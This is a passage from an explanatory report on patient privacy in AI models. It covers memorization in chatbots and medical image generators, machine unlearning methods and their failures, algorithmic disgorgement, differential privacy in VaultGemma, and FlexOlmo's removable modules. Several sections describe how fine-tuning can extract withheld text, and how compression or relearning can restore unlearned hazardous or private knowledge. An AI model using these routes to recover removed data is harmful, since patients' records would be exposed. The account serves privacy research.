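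The experiment shows that a chatbot's weights can contain a text it refuses to repeat. It does not show that anyone could extract Ruth's notes, because a bestseller appears on the web in many copies, while her notes would normally appear in a training set once, or a few times with small changes.

Fine-tuning can also make a chatbot reproduce text it normally withholds. Cooper describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service and recovered parts of newspaper articles. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) claimed that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper argues persuasively that this figure is unreliable. The paper counted matches of only five words, pooled them from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and used prompts that included detailed summaries of the text the model was supposed to recall. It also found some unbroken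 passages of several hundred words, which Cooper accepts as real extraction.

None of this work tested patient records. If a company trained a commercial model on a hospital's notes, it could run the comparison with held-out patients itself, but outsiders would have to rely on what it chose to publish.

### Medical image generators

Hospitals and researchers also train image generators on patients' scans, often hoping to share artificial scans instead of real ones. This protects patients only if the artificial scans are not copies of the real ones.

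In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), Dar and colleagues tested latent diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion, on several kinds of scan. According to *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* by Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), the models had memorized more than 37% of the patient records, and nearly 70% of the images they generated were copies of a patient's scan. Models memorized less when they were smaller or trained on larger datasets, and more when they were trained for too long. The other types of generator Dar and colleagues tested memorized less but produced poorer images.

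A copied brain scan could identify a patient even without a name, because the folds of each person's brain are distinctive. Scardace and colleagues cite earlier work that matched brain scans to patients with 100% accuracy. An attacker would need another scan of the same person, so the risk comes mainly from people with access to medical images. Copies are hard to find because a simple comparison of pixels misses them if the generator has slightly rotated the scan or changed its contrast. Scardace and colleagues built a tool that still recognises the anatomy after such changes.

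In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) used a visual equivalent of canaries, adding an artificial mark, such as a grey circle, to a few training images. Ideally, a generator would learn that some patients have such a mark and draw it on invented patients. The generators they tested instead either left the mark out or reproduced the entire training image that contained it. An unusual prompt made copying more likely because it effectively identified a single training image.

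The generator may copy the scans of patients with a rare condition for anyone who describes the condition precisely enough. It may also leave the condition out, so that a tool trained on the artificial scans never learns to recognise it. A hospital that checks only for copies would miss the second problem.

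## Removing a patient from a trained model

Suppose the university fine-tunes a language model on the notes of Ruth and several thousand other people in its depression study. A year later, she withdraws her consent and asks the team to remove her data. The team can delete her notes the same day, but that won't change the model's weights, so the model will work exactly as before.

The law may not require more than that. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. Ruth can ask the university to erase her data, but the right to erasure does not apply where erasure would seriously impair the research. In the United States, a patient can revoke a written HIPAA authorisation, but this does not affect what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. Researchers often warn participants in the consent form that they will keep any data already collected.

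A team that wants or has to honour Ruth's request fully needs some form of machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data.

### What perfect removal would mean

The natural target is the model the team would have if Ruth had never joined the study. But there is no single such model. Training takes records in a random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare whole ranges of possible models. Write D for the other participants' notes, r for Ruth's, A for the training procedure and U for the removal method. Removal is perfect if

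U(A(D ∪ r), r) has the same distribution as A(D)

If the team many times trained a model with Ruth's data and then removed her data from it, the resulting models would be statistically the same as models trained without her data.

Nobody can confirm a removal by inspecting the weights, because training on the same data can produce different weights, and training on different data can produce similar ones. Ruth would need evidence of how the team produced the new model, such as its training logs.

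The team also cannot subtract Ruth's contribution, even if it recorded every adjustment that her notes caused. Each adjustment starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so her notes slightly changed the adjustments for every patient who came after her.

Even if Ruth's data were perfectly removed, the model could still infer that she has depression if someone typed in her drugs and appointments. Stibbe and colleagues found that a model can infer this about patients who were not in its training data.

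### Retraining, in full or in parts

The simplest method is to delete Ruth's notes and train again from the point before the model first used them. This meets the definition automatically, and it is practical for many medical models. Fine-tuning on a few thousand notes may take only hours. Foresight took four days to train, so a team could in principle retrain a model of that size every month and leave out everyone who had objected since the last run.

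The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes retraining as infeasible for models with tens of billions of weights. That is a little too strong, since developers regularly train new general-purpose models of this size and could leave Ruth's data out of the next one. But they could not retrain every time somebody asked to be removed, and the old weights would stay in use in the meantime.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which gets the same result with less computation. The team divides the patients at random into, say, 20 groups, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. To make a prediction, it runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Only one model was trained on Ruth's notes, so when she withdraws, the team retrains that one and keeps the other 19.

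The team can reduce retraining further by feeding each shard to its model in slices and saving a copy of the weights before each new slice. If Ruth's notes were in the last slice, the team restores the copy saved just before that slice and repeats only the final stage of training.

The saving shrinks quickly as more people withdraw. With S shards and n withdrawals at random, the average share of shards that contain at least one of those people is

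1 − (1 − 1/S)ⁿ

For 20 shards, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with 10 withdrawals and over 99% with 100. The table ignores slices and counts training all 20 models as one full run.

| Withdrawals | Average shards affected | Work if the team handles them together | Work if it handles them one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 20 | 5% of a full run | 5% of a full run |
| 10 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 50% |
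| 60 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 3 full runs |
| 100 | 19.9 of 20 | over 99% | 5 full runs |

If the team waits until it has 100 requests, it might as well retrain the whole model. SISA helps more when patients expect a prompt answer, because handling the requests one at a time then takes the equivalent of five full training runs instead of a hundred. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is below about three times the number of shards. The million people in England who opted out in June 2021 would have affected every shard of any national model.

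In experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 removal requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model had too few examples to learn from. Starting from an already trained model reduced that accuracy loss to about two points.

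The ImageNet result is more relevant to medicine. If a national dataset with 100 rare-disease patients is split into 20 shards, the model for each shard would train on about five of them. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping the people who are most likely to withdraw, so that their requests affect fewer shards. In a hospital, those might be patients with stigmatised conditions, and their shard would then be very different from the others.

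SISA also has to be in place before training starts. If the university trained one model in the ordinary way, it is too late to use shards to remove Ruth's data from it.

### Pushing the weights back

Most unlearning methods for language models start from the finished weights and adjust them further. Training had raised the probability of Ruth's notes, so gradient ascent tries to lower it. The team calls her notes the forget set and adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

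L_GA = E[log π(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to passage y after text x, and E is the average over the forget set.

A logarithm has no lower limit, so the method never finishes. Cutting the probability of a sentence from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000 takes its logarithm from −3.0 to −7.6, and cutting it to 1 in 200,000 takes it to −12.2. The method keeps making large changes to the model to suppress sentences it would no longer produce anyway. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, the model soon lost all usefulness and wrote gibberish. Teams usually add a second term that rewards the model for still predicting the other patients' notes, which helps but does not solve the problem.

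Zhang, Lin and their co-workers changed the formula so that the pushing stops by itself. Negative preference optimization (NPO) minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β)]

where π₀ is the original model and β is a setting that the team chooses. Take β = 1. At the start the two models are identical, the ratio is 1, and a sentence from Ruth's notes contributes 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Once its probability has fallen to a hundredth of the original, it contributes about 0.02. There is almost nothing left to gain, so the method largely leaves that sentence alone. With a β close to zero, NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

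Both methods need Ruth's notes, so a team that had already deleted her file would have to get it back. Making her notes improbable also doesn't produce the model that would have existed without them. If the model assigns her notes a much lower probability than a stranger's, someone with a copy of hers could work out that they had once been in the training set.

### Removal with a guarantee

Neither method comes with a proof that anything has gone. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) offers one for a limited class of models. The guarantee, which *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) also sets out, is slightly weaker than perfect removal. For every set T of possible models,

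e^(−ε) ≤ P(updated model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so any feature of the weights is at most about 10.5% more likely in the updated model than in one retrained without Ruth. Someone who examines the weights therefore learns very little about which of the two models they came from.

The method works for linear models such as logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a patient by a weight and adds up the results. The measure of error that training minimises must be smooth and convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and it must include a penalty on large weights. The team can then use the curvature at the bottom of the bowl to calculate roughly where the lowest point would be without Ruth's data, and move the weights there in one step. Random noise added during training hides the small remaining error, so this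 method too has to be planned in advance.

The error surface of a neural network has many low points, and the removal calculation needs one curvature entry for every pair of weights. A relapse score based on 20 facts needs 400 entries, while Foresight, with 243 million weights, would need about 59 quadrillion. The university could therefore offer Ruth certified removal from a simple relapse score, but not from a language model.

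### How researchers test unlearning

For everything else, the evidence comes from tests. In TOFU, the best known, researchers fine-tune a model on the biographies of 200 invented authors and then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them from anywhere else, and training a comparison model without them takes little compute. Earlier methods struggled to remove even 10%, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues got reasonable results when removing half with negative preference optimization (NPO).

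Scores have risen a good deal since. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 out of 1 when removing 1% of TOFU's authors from a model with 3 billion weights, compared with 0.640 for NPO. The score, assigned by another AI model, combines how much the model has forgotten with how well it still answers other questions. However, the test removed only two authors, both fictional.

MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It tests whether the model still continues the removed passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, whether membership inference still works, and whether the model remains useful for other tasks.

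All of these tests apply to the model as the team leaves it, but hospitals and companies often change a model afterwards. *Unlearning in LLMs* warns that good results on such tests do not guarantee that nobody can recover the data.

### Forgotten text that comes back

Models are often compressed by storing each weight less precisely, so that they run on smaller computers. A hospital that wants to keep patients' notes on its own hardware may well do this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that include a term to protect the model's usefulness. Before compression, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and after compression to 4 bits per weight, they retained 83%.

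The explanation is rounding. With 4 bits, a group of weights whose largest value is 0.8 can only take values in steps of 0.1. Suppose unlearning moved one weight from 0.32 to 0.31. Both round to 0.3, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. With 8 bits, the steps are sixteen times finer, and the two values remain different after rounding. Unlearning methods typically make very small changes because larger ones damage the model.

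Newer methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgetting mostly survived compression to 8 and 4 bits, though the 4-bit models became somewhat less useful. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compares several methods on MUSE. On one measure of how much forgotten content remains, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, rose from 0 to 71 after 4-bit compression, compared with 94 for a compressed model that had unlearned nothing. The paper's own method stayed below 1.

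That last figure is less perfect than it looks, because a model retrained without the text scored 14. A score below 1 means the method suppressed the text more than leaving it out of training would have. This is good for secrecy, but it is not what Bourtoule and colleagues meant by unlearning.

Unlearning is less robust to further training. In a relearning attack, someone briefly fine-tunes the model on the removed material and measures how much comes back. *BLADE* reports that its method is weakened by this attack, despite the near-perfect TOFU score. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a modest amount of retraining to models that had unlearned hazardous facts about biology and hacking. Models treated with two of the methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some other models seemed to resist retraining only because unlearning had already badly damaged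 them.

Fine-tuning on Ruth's notes would teach them to any model, even one that had never been trained on them, so the useful comparison is with a model retrained without them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison on the TOFU benchmark and found that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO rapidly recovered the removed biographies. The paper's new method resisted recovery better but still fell short of retraining, so some trace of the biographies had remained.

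An attacker who has Ruth's notes also has little need of the model. A greater worry for patients is that harmless training can also undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made a model unlearn questions about business, then reversed this by fine-tuning it on subjects such as chemistry. The paper's own tests suggest that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. Discharge summaries all follow much the same structure, so a hospital that removed Ruth's data from its model and then updated the model on next year's patients might unintentionally restore her data, although nobody seems to have tested this on medical notes.

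*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this weakness to existing methods mostly altering the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily restores. Changes to weaker patterns last longer, and models treated with a method that targets those patterns recovered much less of the removed knowledge. Like the other methods, however, it offers no guarantee.

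### Tests on medical records

Patients' records are harder to separate from one another than invented biographies are, because people with the same illness have much in common. Three recent tests use real clinical data.

In *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MedForget from the chest X-rays and reports of 64 patients, whom they divided among eight invented hospitals. They fine-tuned a medical model on all the data, then tried to remove the data of a quarter of the hospitals from the model. They scored the model out of 100 on how accurately it reproduced what the reports said.

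| Model | Removed hospitals | Remaining hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Retrained without them | 19.1 | 97.6 |
| Best unlearning method | 38.6 | 53.2 |

Wu and colleagues' own method performed best, but it only partly erased what the model had learned about the removed hospitals, and it also erased nearly half of what the model had learned about the others. The researchers had tuned every method to cause roughly that much loss for the remaining patients. A gentler setting would have done less damage, but presumably it would also have erased less about the removed hospitals. On multiple-choice questions about those hospitals, the model still got 98.2% right, compared with 68.6% for the retrained model.

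Wu and colleagues also tried to recover deleted sections of reports by giving the model the names of the hospital, the patient and the study. This worked better when they had removed only the section or the study than when they had removed the whole patient or hospital. Someone who withdraws a single episode of care may therefore be less protected than someone who withdraws everything.

Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *AMNESIA*, trained a language model on 8,820 patient notes from published case reports and on questions about each patient. They then tried four methods of removing randomly chosen patients. Two left the model as useful as before, but it barely forgot anyone. With the third, the model forgot almost everything because it just repeated the same tokens. The fourth kept the model useful until the researchers removed a fifth of the patients, when the model collapsed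 too. Even when the model no longer discussed a patient in response to the original questions, new questions could still draw out facts about that patient.

Removing many patients with the same disease made the model worse at answering questions about the others who had it. As Davoudi and colleagues removed more cancer patients, the model's score on questions about the remaining ones fell from about 0.83 to 0.37 with two of the removal methods, while its answers about other diseases barely got worse. The test was extreme, though, since the largest removal took out 2,205 of 2,669 cancer patients.

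Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *REMEDI*. They trained models to recognise ten common diagnoses from the notes of intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, then removed between 64 and 1,513 records. In one test, they removed 128 records from a model that scored 0.60 on new patients. Gradient ascent alone cut the score to 0.06. With SCRUB, a method that alternates between disrupting the model's answers on the removed records and restoring its answers on the rest, the score was 0.62. SCRUB was also the only method that kept both tested models stable for larger removals, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that it offers the best balance of usefulness and privacy.

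The results show that the model remained useful, but they don't establish that unlearning protected patients' privacy. The membership test gives 0 when the model shows no trace of the removed patients and 1 when the trace is unmistakable. The original model scored 0.04 before any patients were removed, so the test had almost nothing to detect. After SCRUB, the model was slightly better at diagnosing the patients it was supposed to forget. Most likely, a model that only sorts notes into ten categories retains little about any one person. That would be good for the patients, but it would make the model a poor test of unlearning.

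None of the three tests involved removing just one person. The smallest removals were 64 records in REMEDI, 441 patients in AMNESIA and a quarter of the patients in MedForget. Requests like Ruth's will mostly come one at a time, and there is little evidence on how well these methods handle them.

### Removal, suppression and the law

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from using one word for different goals. Removing data from a model, keeping information out of its outputs, and complying with a law are separate goals, and achieving one does not ensure the others.

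In Ruth's case, removal means that her notes no longer influence the weights. Of the methods above, only full retraining and SISA achieve this exactly. Both still require the team to decide what counts as her data. If her sister's notes mention the overdose, a search for Ruth's patient number will not find that passage, and deleting it would alter the record of someone who has not withdrawn. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with family photographs.

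Suppression means that the model does not reveal the overdose, whatever its weights contain. Gradient ascent and NPO mostly do this, and so does a filter that checks answers before users see them. The filter itself has to contain some information about Ruth to recognise what to block. No form of unlearning stops a user from reintroducing the information in a prompt.

The law may require removal, suppression, or something else. Bogen and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers often assume the GDPR's right to erasure extends to trained models, although lawyers are still arguing about it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to remove certain results from searches in the EU, but not from every version of its search engine worldwide. Suppression was enough in that case, because Google did not have to delete the underlying information. A filter would not satisfy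 a rule that required a developer to take a record out of its training data.

One reply is that this standard is too strict. Most privacy laws ask for reasonable steps, and *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* accepts that weaker notions of removal may meet the data owner's expectations. Bogen and colleagues largely agree. They suggest that regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts, and should not impose huge fines because a model still occasionally produces something similar. But Davoudi and colleagues say that relying on the methods they tested to fulfil deletion requests would create "a false sense of privacy compliance". The two positions are compatible if the hospital is honest with the patient. The university could defend the claim that it has made the model less likely to repeat the patient's notes, but it would usually be false to say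 that the patient has been removed.

Another reply is that the methods are getting better, but most of the progress is in suppression. Bogen and colleagues thought major technical improvement unlikely in the near future, and the 2026 results on compression suggest they were somewhat too pessimistic. Their basic distinction still holds, as the score of 1 against 14 on MUSE illustrates.

Bogen and colleagues also suggest that suppression is often what people care about. That seems right for a patient who fears disclosure, but not for one who objects to the use itself. If Ruth withdrew because the university had started working with an insurer, a model that never mentions her but still uses what it learned from her notes does not meet her objection. They acknowledge this when they discuss consent. They say that if the complaint is that nobody agreed to the training, suppressing outputs may be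 irrelevant, and it may not matter that the model can still make inferences about the person from other people's data.

The argument is less discouraging for small medical models. A team that can retrain in a few hours or days can remove Ruth's data exactly by retraining without it, so it doesn't have to choose between goals. Most of the difficulties above arise only because retraining is too expensive. When it is, the next best option is to design the model so that one person's data is easy to remove later.

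### Deleting the whole model

A regulator can avoid the technical problem of removing a patient's data from a model by ordering the developer to destroy the model. US lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, obtained such an order in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo.

The companies marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and, according to the FTC, collected their personal information without their parents' permission. The National Law Review's *FTC Settles Children’s Privacy Case with WW (formerly Weight Watchers)* reports that children could easily get around the app's age check, and that hundreds who had signed up as 13 or older later changed their age to under 13. The companies kept the data indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it. The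 Department of Justice brought the case on the FTC's behalf, and the companies settled, agreeing to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy the algorithms they had derived from it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that the FTC's settlement order requires deletion of "affected work product", including any models developed with the improperly obtained data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* adds that this applies to models developed wholly or partly from that data. The FTC had used this remedy against Cambridge Analytica in 2019 and the photo app Everalbum in 2021, but never under the children's privacy law.

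This approach has two advantages over unlearning. Nobody has to measure how much a child's food diary influenced the weights or prove that the influence is gone. The company also loses the benefit of the data, so it gains nothing by training first and removing the traces later, as it might under the EDPB's approach.

Deleting the whole model suits Ruth's situation less well than Kurbo's. The FTC alleged that Kurbo had collected children's data unlawfully from the beginning, while Ruth gave hers willingly and later changed her mind. Several thousand other participants still consent, and some of their doctors may be using the model. Bogen and colleagues regard deleting a whole model because one person asked as an extreme reading of the right to erasure. The companies in the Kurbo case also accepted the order as part of a settlement, whereas a developer with a model worth billions would fight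 one.

Suppose a company unlawfully trains a general-purpose chatbot on thousands of psychiatric notes, and a regulator orders it to delete the model. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers and only sells access, the order can work, because the company can switch the model off and delete its copies and backups. The main obstacles are the cost and the disruption to customers.

If the company has published the weights, the order binds the company but not people in other countries who have already downloaded the model. The company can stop distributing it and ask the websites that host it to take it down, but the downloaded copies would remain, as copies of LAION's list did after LAION withdrew it. An order might still persuade a European hospital to switch to another model, because the hospital has to check for such findings, but it would be unlikely to persuade someone running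 the model at home.

Besides copying published models, people fine-tune them, compress them, merge them with others and use their outputs to train new ones. Read literally, an order against anything developed "in part" from the notes might cover all the resulting models, though the company would have no list of them. If the company had used the chatbot's answers to help train its own later models, the order might even cover those. A regulator would probably apply the order much more narrowly, and the further a model is from the original weights, the harder it is to say that it still derives from the patients' notes.

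Deleting a model is most dependable when the model has never left one place, as is the case with Foresight. If a regulator ordered Foresight destroyed, NHS England could comply without finding copies held by others.

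## Training designs that limit or separate each patient's data

Unlearning and deletion start after a patient's data has already affected the model's weights. Developers can also limit beforehand how much any one record can change the model, as Google did with VaultGemma in 2025. Or they can confine each group's data to a removable part of the model, as in SISA and the Allen Institute for AI's 2025 project, FlexOlmo. Neither VaultGemma nor FlexOlmo used hospital records, so their results are only a rough guide to what would happen in medicine.

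### A limit on what one record can change

VaultGemma is a language model with 1 billion weights, which Google trained from scratch with differential privacy and released for anyone to download. Differential privacy limits how much one unit of training data can change the result of training. The unit might be a passage of text, a document or everything about one patient. Take a training procedure M, a dataset D, and a second dataset D′ that differs from D in one unit. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

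P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

and the same is true with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Certified removal offers a similar guarantee, but differential privacy covers every unit in advance. If the unit is Ruth's whole record and ε is small, the finished model is already statistically close to one trained without her.

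Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that Ruth's data was or was not in the training set, and then examines the model. Ignoring δ, the evidence can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so the attacker's certainty that her data was there cannot exceed

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For an ε of 2, e^ε is about 7.39 and the cap is about 88%. The cap holds against every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, and most real attackers would do much worse, though 88% still sounds high for someone whose presence in the dataset would reveal her diagnosis.

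### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, each passage produces a gradient, which is a list of proposed changes with one number for each weight. An unusual passage, such as the one about the bakery fire, can produce a very large gradient. Google's engineers therefore clipped each one. If g is the gradient, ‖g‖ its overall length and C the limit, the clipped version is

g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

If the limit on gradient length is 1, the program shortens a gradient of length 8 to length 1 by dividing every number in it by 8, and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. It then adds up the clipped gradients from a large batch of passages, adds random noise to the total, and uses the noisy average to adjust the weights.

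*VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, gives an average batch size of about 518,000 passages and a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit for the noise on each weight. This noise obscures the contribution of any one passage. The model still learns patterns that thousands of passages share, because those passages push the weights in the same direction.

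The guarantee also holds however the model is later modified, which *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) calls the post-processing property. Compressing VaultGemma therefore cannot weaken the limit on its original training data, whereas compressing an unlearned model can bring back text that unlearning was meant to remove.

However, the guarantee does not cover data added later, so if a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on its own notes in the ordinary way, those notes have no protection. Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, says that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance" and that its size suits custom models that are "private by design". A hospital could easily take this to mean that its own notes are protected too. The technical report warns of the opposite mistake, applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which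 leaves personal data from pretraining exposed.

### What Google measured

VaultGemma's ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. To test for memorization, the researchers took roughly a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They also counted near-copies that differed by up to 10%. They found no memorization in VaultGemma and some in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

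The protection made VaultGemma much less accurate. The table compares its percentage of correct answers with those of Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without the protection, and a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
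| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the model about five years behind models without such protection. Gemma 3's newer training recipe may explain some of the gap.

The general knowledge result is the most worrying for medicine, because clipping and noise suppress rare information, whether it is a private detail about one patient or a useful fact about a rare disease. More data helps, because even a rare disease then appears in many records, but training also takes more computation. Sinha and McKenna found that developers using differential privacy should train a much smaller model than usual, with much larger batches.

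### Why the unit matters

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 760 words. Google's engineers split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee.

That is a natural choice for web text, where nobody knows whose data is whose, but it would suit Ruth's notes badly. If her psychiatrists pasted the paragraph about the overdose into ten notes, and these ended up in ten sequences, the simplest way to bound their combined effect would be to multiply ε by ten.

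| Sequences about Ruth | Bound on ε | Cap on an attacker's certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.9999998% |

An ε of 20 provides almost no privacy guarantee. This is a worst-case bound, and an attacker might learn very little, but the university could no longer use the formula to show that. Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. They say that protecting each user rather than each sequence would be better where the data maps clearly to people, as medical records do.

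*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that when differential privacy is applied to each record rather than each person, people who contribute more records get weaker protection. In a hospital, this means weaker protection for the patients who have been ill the longest.

### Differential privacy on medical data

Researchers who apply differential privacy to clinical text have mostly used the smaller privacy unit. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, using 44,778 summaries from MIMIC-III. They measured performance with a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of assigned codes that were correct with the share of correct codes that the model found. The model trained without differential privacy scored 0.52. The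 best models trained with it scored 0.26 at an ε of 2 and 0.33 at an ε of 6. To reach 0.33, they first trained two larger models with differential privacy, used them to generate and label artificial summaries, and trained the final model on those summaries.

The model lost between a third and a half of its score, and the guarantee covered only one summary at a time. A patient admitted five times would have five separately protected summaries. The protection may also have reduced the risk only slightly, because membership inference scored just 0.57 against the unprotected model, where 0.5 is guessing. Against the protected models, it was no better than guessing.

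*PrivMedChat* (2026), a method for training medical chatbots, also protects each example. It defines protection for all of one patient's data only as an extension for developers who need it.

The clearest medical test of patient-level protection uses heart tracings instead of text. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied a harm that can occur without an attacker. A model that has memorized a patient's old, healthy tracings may miss a new illness when she comes back, because her new tracing resembles the old ones. For each experiment, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, then compared predictions for a patient's later tracings between models that had trained on her earlier ones and models that had not. Without differential privacy, models were more likely to miss a new condition in patients whose data they had trained on, although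 the number of extra missed diagnoses was modest.

Protecting each tracing separately reduced the effect but did not remove it, even at an ε of 1. Protecting each patient instead almost eliminated it. In a Boston hospital's dataset, training on a patient's earlier data noticeably changed the prediction for at most two later tracings, and in a larger dataset of 1.8 million patients, it noticeably changed none.

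This was true even at an ε of 1,000, where the formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. Protection can therefore be good in practice despite a weak guarantee, at least against this harm. At that setting, however, the researchers could still detect the effect of training on up to 74,070 of the older tracings in the Boston data.

Diagnostic accuracy fell as the protection became stronger. Knolle and colleagues think their experiment overstates the loss, because they protected patients by keeping only one tracing for each. In the larger dataset, this cut the training tracings from 6.1 million to 1.8 million. They also used small models of 1.9 million weights, so the loss of accuracy for a large language model could be very different. Even patient-level protection has gaps because it treats patients as unrelated, and a sister's notes may also mention a patient's overdose.

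Differential privacy addresses disclosure but not the other two ways purpose limitation can fail. The model still trains on Ruth's notes, and she may not have agreed to that. Differential privacy also does not prevent new uses of the model, because it preserves the patterns that many patients share, which an insurer would want for scoring callers.

### FlexOlmo: a module for each data owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets several organisations contribute to one language model without pooling their data. It starts with a model with 7 billion weights, trained on public web text. Each layer has an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. A data owner downloads the model, adds a second copy of the feed-forward parts and trains only that copy on its own data. The owner then hands over the new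 copy, called a module, and keeps the data.

Because all the owners train alongside the same frozen model, their modules work together even though nobody has trained them together. At each layer, a router decides which modules to use for each token:

y = Σᵢ softmax(r(x)ᵢ) · Mᵢ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, Mᵢ(x) is the output of module i, and r(x)ᵢ is a score for how well the token matches that owner's data. The softmax turns the scores into weightings. The sum covers only the modules with the highest scores, four of eight in the full model. To leave an owner out, the operator deletes that owner's module and router entry, without retraining.

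Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, computer code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The public model averaged 42.4 across 31 tasks and the full FlexOlmo averaged 52.4, a rise of about 24%, although the paper's headline figure is 41%. Most of the gain came from a few subjects. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, while the score on nine general multiple-choice tests rose only from 68.7 to 70.8.

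A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four modules scored 47.8. A model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 but used twice as much computation. Keeping the data separate therefore lowered performance, but far less than differential privacy lowered VaultGemma's.

When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

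### What a module can leak

While a module is in place, it can disclose its training data like any other set of weights. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 of the mathematics documents and generated ten continuations for each document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They could extract 0.1% of the documents from the public model even though it had not trained on them, presumably because some text is predictable. The rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo and 1.6% for an ordinary model trained further on the same documents.

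Those rates are low, but a hospital with 10,000 patients would not want to expose 60 of them. Patients' notes might also leak more than mathematical text does, because clinicians copy so much from one note to the next. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their modules with differential privacy. That would reintroduce much of the accuracy loss, though only in that owner's module.

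*MetaMoE* (2026), which presents a competing design, identifies a smaller leak in the router. Each data owner's router entry starts as an average over that owner's private data, so sharing the entry reveals a statistic about the data. This matters more for a small dataset, where each person has a larger effect on the average.

### How complete is the removal?

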